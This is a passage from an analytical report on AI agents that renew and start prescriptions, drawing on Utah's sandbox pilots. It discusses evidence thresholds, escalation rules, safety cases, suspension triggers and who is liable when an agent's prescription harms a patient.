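Nolla's pilot extends the agent's authority from renewing prescriptions to starting them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that assesses photographs of an adult's face and answers to structured questions, then chooses from treatments that clinicians approved in advance. It cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service costs from $4.99 a month.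 Starting a treatment usually needs more judgment than continuing one, but a wrong acne cream is a much smaller problem than a wrong blood thinner, so Utah's sequence is easier to defend than it first appears.

The state has approved two other health pilots, neither of which had begun by early October. August AI will renew routine prescriptions. Expect Fitness will assess adult women online and design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy.

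### Reports, insurance and results so far

Doctronic must report each month how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* adds a quarterly public report for companies in the sandbox. The report should compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other. The Office says it verifies the key figures itself. In October, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, who will vet new proposals.

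Companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol any patients. The Center for Data Innovation, which supports the sandbox, regards this cover as the way to ensure accountability. The requirement matters because Doctronic's own terms of service had denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In May the Office proposed removing the denial and exempting renewals from the cap.

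The published results are limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about convenience and languages other than English.

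In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). By Tanner's account in November, a licensed practitioner still authorized every request. If that is right, ten months of the pilot have produced evidence about the AI under supervision but none about renewals delegated to it.

### What a run without errors proves

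Even if a physician checks 100 of Nolla's prescriptions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could be well above zero. A system that makes occasional errors will often get through 100 cases without one.

If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

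(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases checked, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that writes 100 acne prescriptions without an error could still have an error rate of about one in 33. At that rate, about 15 of the next 500 patients would receive a wrong prescription before anyone checked it. A regulator could reasonably accept this for a cream that irritates the skin, but it might want a limit of 1 in 1,000 for a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Showing that the agent meets that limit takes 3,000 cases without an error.

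A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so bringing that limit down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 cases. Legion's pass marks allow up to four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If every disagreement were an error by the AI, the upper limits would be about 3.6 and 1.6 per cent. Many will be matters of opinion, but somebody has to examine each one to determine whether the AI was wrong.

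Grouping drugs also hides how little evidence there is for any one of them. Doctronic's cardiovascular class includes more than 35 products, from statins to nitroglycerin. If five of its 250 renewals were for ramipril and all five were correct, the upper limit on the error rate for ramipril alone would be 45 per cent. Nobody would expect the rate to be that high, because the AI uses the same process for similar drugs. But that expectation is based on how the system works, and the five correct renewals add almost nothing to the evidence for it.

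### Why the true limit is higher

The rule of three assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only a fraction d of them, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(n × d). At the illustrative catch rate of 60 per cent used earlier, 250 renewals with no detected errors give a limit of 2 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 5,000 such renewals.

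A high agreement rate can be a warning that physicians are deferring to the AI. Suppose two physicians who assess renewals independently disagree in 5 of 100 cases, but a physician who sees the AI's recommendation disagrees with it in only 1 of 100. Deference is a more likely explanation than the AI matching her judgment better than her colleagues do. Utah's required comparison with human disagreement is valuable for this reason, but it is fair only if reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer.

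Small pilots are unlikely to detect rare harms. If one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious injury, a pilot of 500 renewals has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. A service that issued 100,000 renewals a year would cause about ten. The phases can show whether an AI often misreads labels, but for rare injuries the state has to rely on choosing drugs carefully and on reports from pharmacists and hospitals long after the pilot.

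The evidence is also specific to the version that the company tested. If the supplier replaces the AI model after renewal 240, the practice has ten cases for the new model, plus any evidence it can justify carrying over from the old one. For ramipril, it could carry over a good deal if the rules and the policy gate were unchanged. It could carry over much less for hospital letters, because the model makes the judgment there.

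A change in the mix of patients has a similar effect. Suppose an AI makes errors in 0.1 per cent of renewals for healthy patients and 5 per cent for frail ones. If 2 per cent of the pilot's patients are frail, the overall error rate is about 0.2 per cent. If the service then attracts people who cannot get to a doctor, and the frail share reaches 20 per cent, the overall rate rises to about 1.1 per cent with no change in the software. The Office concedes in its memorandum that it does not know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients.

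### How accurate are the agents?

Doctronic's application relied on a study comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's better in 36.1 per cent of cases. Doctronic's chief executive and a co-founder are among the study's authors.

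It is odd that a fifth of the diagnoses differed while nearly all the treatments agreed. Either the differing diagnoses led to the same treatment or the test of agreement was loose. The larger problem is that the study's setting differs from prescription renewal. A patient with a sore throat presents a new complaint, whereas a patient on ramipril may feel well while her potassium rises. The study is some evidence that the AI can reason about medicine, but weak evidence that it can recognize when a renewal should not be treated as routine.

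Nolla's figure has a similar weakness. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its treatment recommendations in real cases. Nobody can judge that rate without knowing whether the other recommendations were dangerous or the clinicians simply preferred another cream.

CliniCARE-Bench tests agents on work closer to a practice's own. The agent searches a patient's full record to answer an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the earlier creatinine level, establish when the scan was done, check whether the patient was already on dialysis and apply the clinical definition. It may also answer that the data are missing or the case is ambiguous. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's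 Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. Newer models would probably do better. These questions are harder than whether a blood test is in date, but they are much like the ones a hospital letter raises. An agent that got a quarter of them wrong would be no use unsupervised.

### Choosing when the agent accepts and when it escalates

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, argue that the decision should depend on whether a practice can identify the cases the agent gets wrong and send them to a person, rather than on the agent's accuracy. Their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), sets a combined target for the agent and its human reviewers, then searches for the cheapest way to meet it.

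The agent first completes a set of cases with known answers and states its confidence in each answer. Software then tries different rules for accepting or escalating answers and selects the cheapest one that meets the target. Finally, the evaluators freeze that rule and test it on cases that were not used to choose it. Without this last step, a rule could look good only because it happened to suit the first set.

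Suppose two agents each misjudge 50 of 1,000 hospital letters, and the practice will tolerate no more than 10 misfiled letters. The first agent is confident about 600 letters, of which nine are wrong, so a clinician has to read the other 400. The second is confident about 800, also with nine wrong, which leaves 200 to read. Both are 95 per cent accurate, but the second halves the clinician's reading because it is unsure about fewer of the letters it judged correctly.

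The audit test, which covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases, found something similar. To qualify at a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 per cent, though their accuracy was almost the same. A practice would never accept 76 per cent for prescriptions, and at a stricter target both shares might rise steeply. The method is more useful than the numbers. Utah's question is how many cases a physician should review before stepping back, while the method addresses which cases she should keep reviewing.

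READY still relies on counting cases, so a rule that qualifies on one set of patients may fail on another. An agent's stated confidence may also become less reliable after an update. The practice would have to repeat the last step with new cases whenever its patients or the agent changed.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Engineers have long used safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. Liu and Liu would require one before an organisation delegates clinical actions. Unlike a pass mark, a safety case has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, so critics can challenge a particular step.

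For ramipril, the main claim might be that this version of the agent, under this version of the policy, issues fewer than one prescription in 1,000 that a GP would have refused on safety grounds. Four further claims would have to be true:

- The eight conditions are clinically right. A pharmacist who did not write them could check each against current guidance.
- The gate applies them. Testers would submit proposals that break each condition in turn and confirm that none gets through.
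- The records are accurate enough. Staff would telephone a sample of patients and compare what they take with what the EHR lists.
- Staff would discover the remaining mistakes in time to help the patient. The practice could plant errors in the log and see how long they take to surface.

Reviewed renewals provide some evidence on all four claims but don't settle any of them. The third claim is probably the weakest, because if the record contains a wrong dose, neither the gate nor a reviewer who sees only the same record would detect it.

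Low case volume is a practical obstacle for small practices. A practice that renews ramipril 150 times a month would need 20 months to accumulate 3,000 reviewed cases, or nearly three years to reach the 5,000 needed at a 60 per cent catch rate. The supplier would almost certainly have changed the model by then. Twenty-five such practices could reach 5,000 together in about six weeks if they used the same version and the same policy. Practices can therefore pool evidence about the agent, but each still has to provide evidence about its own records. A standard that required every small practice to produce all the evidence alone would in effect forbid delegation, or encourage practices to claim evidence they did not have.

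The case should also state which outcomes the practice will track once the agent is in use. Utah plans to track safety, workload, cost, how quickly patients get their medicine and whether they keep taking it. For ramipril, the practice should add the share of patients with overdue blood tests, which would show the gradual loss of monitoring described earlier.

### Taking authority back

Utah's Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. These powers are strong, but an official has to decide to use them. A practice also needs triggers that suspend the agent automatically, because the people who would otherwise make that decision would have to take back the agent's work the same day, which gives them a reason to delay.

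| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restoring authority |
|---|---|---|
| A patient suffers serious harm that the agent may have caused | Suspend that action for every patient | A clinician outside the practice has reviewed the cause |
| The supplier changes the AI model | Return the action to A2 | The new version passes the old tests and a fresh set of reviewed cases |
| The weekly sample contains two or more errors | Return that drug to A2 | The owner has found the cause and tested the correction |
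| The EHR lists a prescription that the gate does not | Suspend all the agent's actions | Technical staff have closed the other route |
| Nobody has reviewed the log for two weeks | Return all delegated actions to A2 | Reviews have resumed, with time set aside for them |

The third trigger is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Suppose the practice accepts an error rate of 1 per cent and checks 20 renewals a week. Two or more errors will turn up by chance in about 1.7 per cent of weeks, so the practice can expect a tolerable one false alarm a year, roughly. If the true rate rises to 5 per cent, the trigger has only a 26 per cent chance of firing in any week and takes about four weeks on average to fire. An agent that issues 200 renewals a week would have issued nearly 40 wrong prescriptions by then.

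Checking 60 a week and acting on three errors gives a similar rate of false alarms but detects the change in under two weeks. It also triples the reviewing. The extra work seems worthwhile for drugs that can do serious harm, but probably not for acne cream.

Suspending the agent would return 200 renewals a week to GPs who have filled that time with other work. A practice with no plan for those requests will hesitate to suspend, so the safety case should include one. A practice will also be more willing to return one drug to A2 than to switch off the whole agent, which is a good reason to grant authority drug by drug.

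### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also objected that they learned of the program only after it had started.

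The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board was advisory and should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

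The reply answers the case for stopping phase 1, but it does much less to address the board's main worry about what happens once the physician is less involved. For that, the state relies on the company showing consistent safety in one phase before it enters the next, and the strength of that assurance depends on the numbers above.

The complaint about consultation was stronger in April than it is now. Dr Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the message had been "no, you don't have a say in it". The same story, carried by ABC News, described the pilot's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors. The board has since formed a working group that regularly discusses proposals with the Office, but it still cannot veto them.

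### Public Citizen's objection, and the care patients now get

Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, and ten other organisations object to the staged approach itself. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems* warns that reviewing an initial batch before letting the AI act could make human review "episodic rather than continuous". It also notes that much of the evidence comes from simulations or the companies. It calls for every renewal to remain attributable to a clinician who meaningfully reviews the patient's circumstances.

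That principle would rule out renewals at A3 however accurate the AI became. It is also in tension with the letter's argument that busy physicians under pressure tend to rubber-stamp what software recommends. If they do, requiring a physician's review protects patients less than the signatories hope. The signatories partly address this by asking boards to demand records of when clinicians override the AI. But Utah has so far published nothing that answers the complaint about evidence.

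The state's best reply is that critics compare the AI's renewals with ideal ones instead of the ones patients get. According to the Office's memorandum, covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can issue an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed with 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic makes a similar case. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes the technology will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

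Comparing the AI with existing care is right in principle, because a woman with five tablets left and no doctor does not have a careful GP as her alternative to Doctronic. But the memorandum compares how much information each route provides, not how patients fare. In Utah, a pharmacist's emergency refill covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed and is meant to last until the patient reaches a prescriber, whereas Doctronic takes the prescriber's place. The memorandum calls the comparison "not a complete defense" of the model.

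The benefit also depends on who uses the service. Renewing ramipril without a recent blood test may well be the safer option for a patient who would otherwise stop taking it, but it removes a safeguard for one whose GP would have insisted on the test. The pilot could attract both kinds of patient, and an agreement rate cannot be used to tell them apart.

A randomized comparison could show whether the AI makes more unsafe decisions than the usual process. The state could randomly assign requests to one or the other, have physicians judge the decisions without knowing which process produced them, and track patients' missed doses, overdue tests and hospital visits. If about 1 per cent of decisions were unsafe under either process, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point would take roughly 4,900 requests in each group, assuming the usual 80 per cent power and a one-sided 5 per cent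 test. That is far more than phase 1 requires, but not many for a service meant to reduce the workload of doctors across a whole state.

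## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the woman on ramipril comes to harm seven months after the December renewal. Her overdue blood test in December was normal, with a potassium of 4.5 mmol/L. In June 2027 a nurse takes another sample at her medicines review, and the laboratory reports a potassium of 6.3, high enough to need prompt action. A receptionist files the report under "Hospital letters" instead of "Blood results" and marks it as read, so no GP sees it and the figure is never entered in the potassium field. In July she asks for another 28 tablets. The policy gate finds December's result, all eight conditions are met, and the agent issues the prescription. Eleven days later she develops an abnormal heart rhythm, collapses and breaks her hip.

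Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that renewals are relatively low in risk, but that a clinician might need to step in, for example when laboratory values are worrying.

### Four ways of answering for a harm

Professional discipline is about whether someone is fit to practise. A licensing body can warn a doctor, restrict her work or revoke her licence. It pays the patient nothing and has no power over the receptionist or the software company.

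Negligence is the usual route to compensation. The woman must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused her injury. An employer also answers for its employees' carelessness (vicarious liability), so she can sue the practice over the misfiled report.

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, whether or not the maker was careless. The court examines the product's safety instead of anyone's conduct.

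Finally, someone has to tell the patient what happened and why. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires practices to inform patients of serious safety incidents and apologise. The practice owes her an explanation even if nobody was at fault, and even if she receives compensation.

### If a GP signed the prescription

At A2, a GP released the July prescription with a click. Four parties could have prevented the harm, at different times.

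| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The GP who signed | Whether this prescription went out | That the nurse took blood in June and no result followed |
| Dr Shah, who wrote the policy | The eight conditions | That results go missing |
| The practice | Filing, staffing, time for review and the choice of agent | How often staff misfile reports |
| The developer | What the agent reads and what the screen shows | Similar failures at other practices, if it collected reports of them |

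The GP's liability depends largely on what her screen showed. If it showed only "Potassium 4.5, 10 December", most careful colleagues would have signed too, and a negligence claim against her would probably fail. If it also showed "Sample taken 14 June, no result", she should have asked where the result was. The developer designed the screen, so its choices partly determine whether she was negligent.

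Utah's draft legislation of November 2026 would write this reasoning into law. According to Nonalgorithmic, a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. A jury would decide whether the June entry was enough to alert a reasonable clinician.

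A regulator may judge the same GP more strictly. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses UK doctors, tells them in its prescribing guidance that they are responsible for any prescription they sign. The GMC would still have to decide whether one missed clue made her unfit to practise, and that finding seems unlikely.

Dr Shah had more reason to foresee the problem. The previous December, the agent had escalated the case of a 59-year-old man whose blood result never reached his record. It escalated the case only because his older result was out of date. A ninth condition requiring that no blood sample be awaiting a result would have stopped the woman's renewal as well.

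An old American test helps to show whether leaving it out was careless. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ninth condition would prevent one serious injury in 100,000 renewals, and that such an injury costs £500,000. P × L is then £5 per renewal. If the condition sends two more renewals in every hundred to a GP, and each takes £6 of her time, B is 12 pence per renewal. Courts rarely calculate like this, but the comparison shows why whoever writes a policy has a heavy responsibility. Adding one line to the policy protects every patient on the drug, which is more than a GP can protect by taking more care over the prescriptions she signs.

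The woman's simplest claim is against the practice, because its receptionist misfiled the report. That claim doesn't depend on the AI, and a sensible lawyer would start there. The practice might then try to recover part of any damages it pays from the developer.

The practice could also dispute causation by arguing that a GP working without an agent would have looked at the same potassium field and renewed the same tablets. If so, the filing error caused the injury and the agent made no difference. The decision record cannot settle what a GP would have done, but it shows what the agent read. If the agent opened the misfiled report and issued the prescription anyway, the developer would find that decision much harder to defend.

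### If nobody signed

At A3, if local law allows the agent to prescribe, a GP no longer signs the prescription. The GP's share of the responsibility does not automatically pass to anyone else.

The largest gap is in professional discipline. The GMC's guidance on delegation holds a doctor accountable for her decision to delegate and for the steps she took to keep the patient safe, but not for what the other person then does. That division works when the other person is a nurse, who answers to her own regulator for the rest. Dr Shah might face questions about the missing ninth condition, but no professional body can hold the agent accountable for ignoring the June entry.

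Negligence law has a similar gap. Suppose the practice had also automated its filing, and an agent rather than the receptionist put the report under "Hospital letters". The practice is vicariously liable for careless employees, but software is not an employee and a court cannot easily call it careless. The woman would have to show that the practice itself was at fault for choosing the filing agent, setting it up or failing to check its work. Automation could therefore make her case harder to prove, even though the mistake and the injury were the same.

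Utah's draft closes this gap by treating whoever controls an unreviewed system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the right or practical ability to deploy, configure, limit or disable the system. The patient can recover the full amount from any of them. Nonalgorithmic points out that the text does not rule out a hospital that configures the system. Dr Shah might also be a controller personally, because she can configure and disable the agent. If legislators do not intend that, they should limit the definition to organisations, or few doctors will agree to own a policy.

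The duty to explain is easier to preserve. The practice's policy can name a clinician who will meet any patient the agent harms and have the decision record to hand. If no one is named, a patient may be told only that "the system" renewed her tablets.

### When software counts as a product

Product liability could fill some of these gaps if the law treats software as a product. The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

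A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but if her case is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely. Makers remain liable for defects that arise from updates they control, and they cannot exclude liability to the injured person by contract.

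If the woman lived in the EU, the argument would be about what people may expect of a prescribing agent. The developer would say that its software checked the potassium field, as the practice's policy required, and that no product can be responsible for a report in the wrong folder. She could reply that the agent had permission to read hospital letters and could have searched all of them for the word "potassium" in a second. A GP would not do that for a routine renewal, but people may reasonably expect more of software when the extra checking takes almost no time. If the court found a defect, the receptionist's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the woman.

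The directive also affects practices that write their own software, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If a practice like Burnett Edgar were in the EU, it could be liable as a deployer for careless use and as a manufacturer for a defect.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The agent in this example was already running on 7 December, so the 1985 rules would govern it unless a later update substantially modified it. The Commission also proposed a companion directive to ease negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national negligence law still governs claims against the practice.

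The new directive does not apply in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products as goods and electricity, so it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability law in 2025.

In the United States, a licence agreement can protect a developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a program that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such an agreement makes some sense at A2, but at A3 there may be no doctor making a final decision, so a court should give the clause little weight.

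### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has adopted two policies that are hard to reconcile. In June 2026 its delegates resolved that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. A resolution from the same meeting, described in a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), calls for auditable data on safety and efficacy and for the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI. The AMA also called for audits of insurers' AI whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly, a rule that would suit prescribing agents equally well.

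On 13 October the AMA published a governance framework for AI that takes over clinical functions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes it: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The framework refers to licensing such systems, which according to a footnote means permission to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine.

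The association's liability brief, which followed on 29 October, assigns accountability by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such clauses can require one party to pay the other's losses. A developer held 40 per cent responsible by law could use one to make the practice pay the developer's share.

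In November the AMA went further and called for legislation to protect physicians from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and wants organisations that require staff to use a particular product to answer for the resulting errors. In one of the AMA's examples, which is close to the ramipril case, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to check what the recommendation was based on.

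A patient might ask why physicians who insist on overseeing every decision should be protected when a decision is wrong. The better answer, given in the liability brief, is that physicians should be responsible for the part they could judge. Broad protection would weaken that answer, because if "used as intended" protected any GP who clicked approve, it would also protect one who approved forty renewals without opening them. Utah's presumption avoids this because the patient can rebut it with evidence that the error was visible.

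### The medical boards

State medical boards license and discipline US doctors. Their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted its first AI policy in 2024 through its House of Delegates, which has members from the country's 70 medical and osteopathic boards (FSMB, 2024). The policy made the physician who uses AI ultimately responsible for any harm. According to Law360, the president of the American Medical Association objected that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm.

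The 2024 policy also advised boards to review how their state defines the practice of medicine, so that they can oversee "those who provide healthcare, human or otherwise" (quoted in JD Supra). A board that interpreted the definition this broadly might claim authority over a company whose agent renews prescriptions, although its usual sanctions were designed for individuals.

The FSMB later set up a workgroup on AI, particularly tools that perform clinical functions with little or no physician supervision. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* lists disclosure to patients, documentation and the standard of care for AI tools among the topics the group is to cover. In November 2026 the two organisations addressed physicians' responsibility in a joint report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, published by the AMA.

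The FSMB then released new draft guidance in December. *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reports that the federation wants tighter oversight of AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, and would hold it to the standards that apply to doctors. The House of Delegates is expected to vote on the guidance in April 2027. Approval would not bind anyone immediately, because each board must then adopt the recommendations, and some would need their legislature to change the law.

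A doctor-level standard would excuse the agent in the ramipril case if most competent GPs would also have relied on December's potassium result. The standard may be too lenient for tasks that software can easily do better, such as searching every letter, and too strict where a human would notice something in the patient's voice.

### Giving the software a licence

Utah's AI office notes in the state Department of Commerce's *Policy Work* that Utah's rules for medical practice assume a licensed human does the work. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to keep it that way, and its position in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is that AI cannot be licensed as one. A resolution submitted in June would have gone further, with model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

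Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, in January 2025. The bill would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law if a state statute authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. It does not specify who would pay if a prescription caused harm, who would explain the prescription, or who would lose the authority to prescribe. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, but another member could reintroduce it.

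The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, offers states a fuller model bill. According to Nonalgorithmic, the September version licenses a company to deliver clinical services through AI, including without human supervision of each case. A provisional licence lasts two years and becomes permanent if the AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state does not decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically receives a provisional licence based on its sworn statement. Legislatures in Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions this year but passed neither.

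The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that medicine has always advanced through supervised practice, as it did with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and that clear rules on liability and insurance would give investors enough certainty to invest. It also requires a supermajority for any rule that restricts what AI may do, so that competing professions cannot block AI to protect their income.

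To its credit, the bill recognises a provider–patient relationship between the patient and the service, which gives the patient an obvious party to sue. But it also caps the damages for pain and suffering that companies in a sandbox can owe, and the named medical director is not automatically professionally liable for what the AI does. The bill also grants a licence automatically after 90 days, which is the opposite of default denial, because software could be allowed to treat patients simply because the agency had a backlog.

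Researchers connected with the University of Pennsylvania propose a more cautious system. Eric Bressman suggested in 2025 that regulators treat generative AI like a clinician, with a licence and supervision. In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US health department, funded by fees from developers. Bergman explains the stages in an interview published by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. An AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates in all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty exam. It would then work under supervision in the clinic, with clinicians reviewing its cases, before receiving a licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence would expire after a year or two.

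Bergman argues for allowing autonomy because it could increase the supply of care. The number of doctors limits how much care AI can add by helping them work faster, and heavier workloads may worsen burnout. Software that handles some cases alone could provide care at a rural clinic that has lost its physicians.

The examination is the weakest part of the plan, because leading models would pass it easily and no exam question covers a report in the wrong folder. Bergman's requirement for local testing is more relevant. He observes that clinical risk arises where an organisation deploys the model, and warns that a vendor's good results may not hold for a clinic's own patients. Local tests could have revealed how often the practice's blood results failed to reach the right field.

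Licensing an AI agent would let a regulator withdraw its licence, but would not settle who is responsible when the agent causes harm. An editorial reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* lists defining the responsible parties among the challenges of Bressman's idea. Doctors have a reason to be careful because losing their licence means losing their living. Software has no such incentive, so the sanction works only if it costs the company enough to change what the company does. The Penn plan partly addresses this by placing real responsibility on the organisation that deploys the AI.

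### Must a human always be responsible?

The principle that a human must always be responsible is appealing because it gives the woman with the broken hip a person she can question and stops everyone involved from blaming the machine. Nonalgorithmic, written by the physician Azra Bihorac, argues that a licensed physician can be examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice, whereas a licensed company can only pay or close.

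Requiring "a human" to answer for an agent becomes a problem when that human is whichever doctor was nearest. Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) warned in *Future Healthcare Journal* that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing blame for failures they did not cause. British defence bodies, the mutual organisations that represent doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, share this worry. The Medical Protection Society's research foundation backed a 2025 white paper from the University of York and partners, *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, which recommends reforming product liability before AI tools give clinicians recommendations. Until then, the white paper recommends that the tools provide information and leave the conclusion to the clinician. That would keep AI at this report's level A0, which would protect doctors but give up most of what agents can do.

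Mock-jury research suggests that a doctor can lose in court whether she follows the AI or overrules it. In a Brown University study, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI in the story, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not, 72.9 per cent did. The figure fell to 48.8 per cent when jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. So a GP who rejects an agent's correct advice may look worse than if she had never had an agent. If she accepts wrong advice, she may still have to answer for the prescription she signed. This gives her a reason to agree with the agent whenever she is unsure, which adds to automation bias.

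In a second study, about 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI's flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. People reading short case summaries may not judge as a real jury would, and neither study involved prescriptions. Still, showing GPs the evidence before the agent's proposal may improve their legal position as well as their judgment.

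The principle is easier to defend once the four kinds of answerability are separated. A named person should always owe the patient an explanation and have the power to stop the agent. That doesn't mean she should pay, or lose her licence, for an error that nobody in her position could have seen. An organisation can pay, and a regulator can limit discipline to choices that a professional made. In the ramipril case, Dr Shah could meet the patient, the practice could pay compensation, and the GMC might have no case against anyone.

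### Responsibility in proportion to control

The AMA's liability brief, Utah's draft and much of the academic debate converge on the rule that each party should answer in proportion to what it controlled and could have known. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who thinks courts are moving the same way and says "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

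Under this rule, the practice bears the largest share of responsibility for the July prescription, because of the misfiled report and the gap in the policy that Dr Shah wrote for it. The developer bears some if it knew of similar failures elsewhere or if the screen did not show that the June result was missing. A GP who signed also bears some if they saw that the result was missing, but none if they could not have seen this. If nobody signed, whoever decided that a signature was unnecessary bears the GP's share.

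But control is hard to judge after the event. The practice could switch the agent off, and the developer could change what it reads, so each can say that the other had final control. Hindsight makes this harder, because the misfiled report looks obvious to anyone who already knows it exists. The audit trail can show what the agent read and which rule allowed the action, but not what the developer learned from its other customers, so contracts or courts have to require the developer to disclose that.

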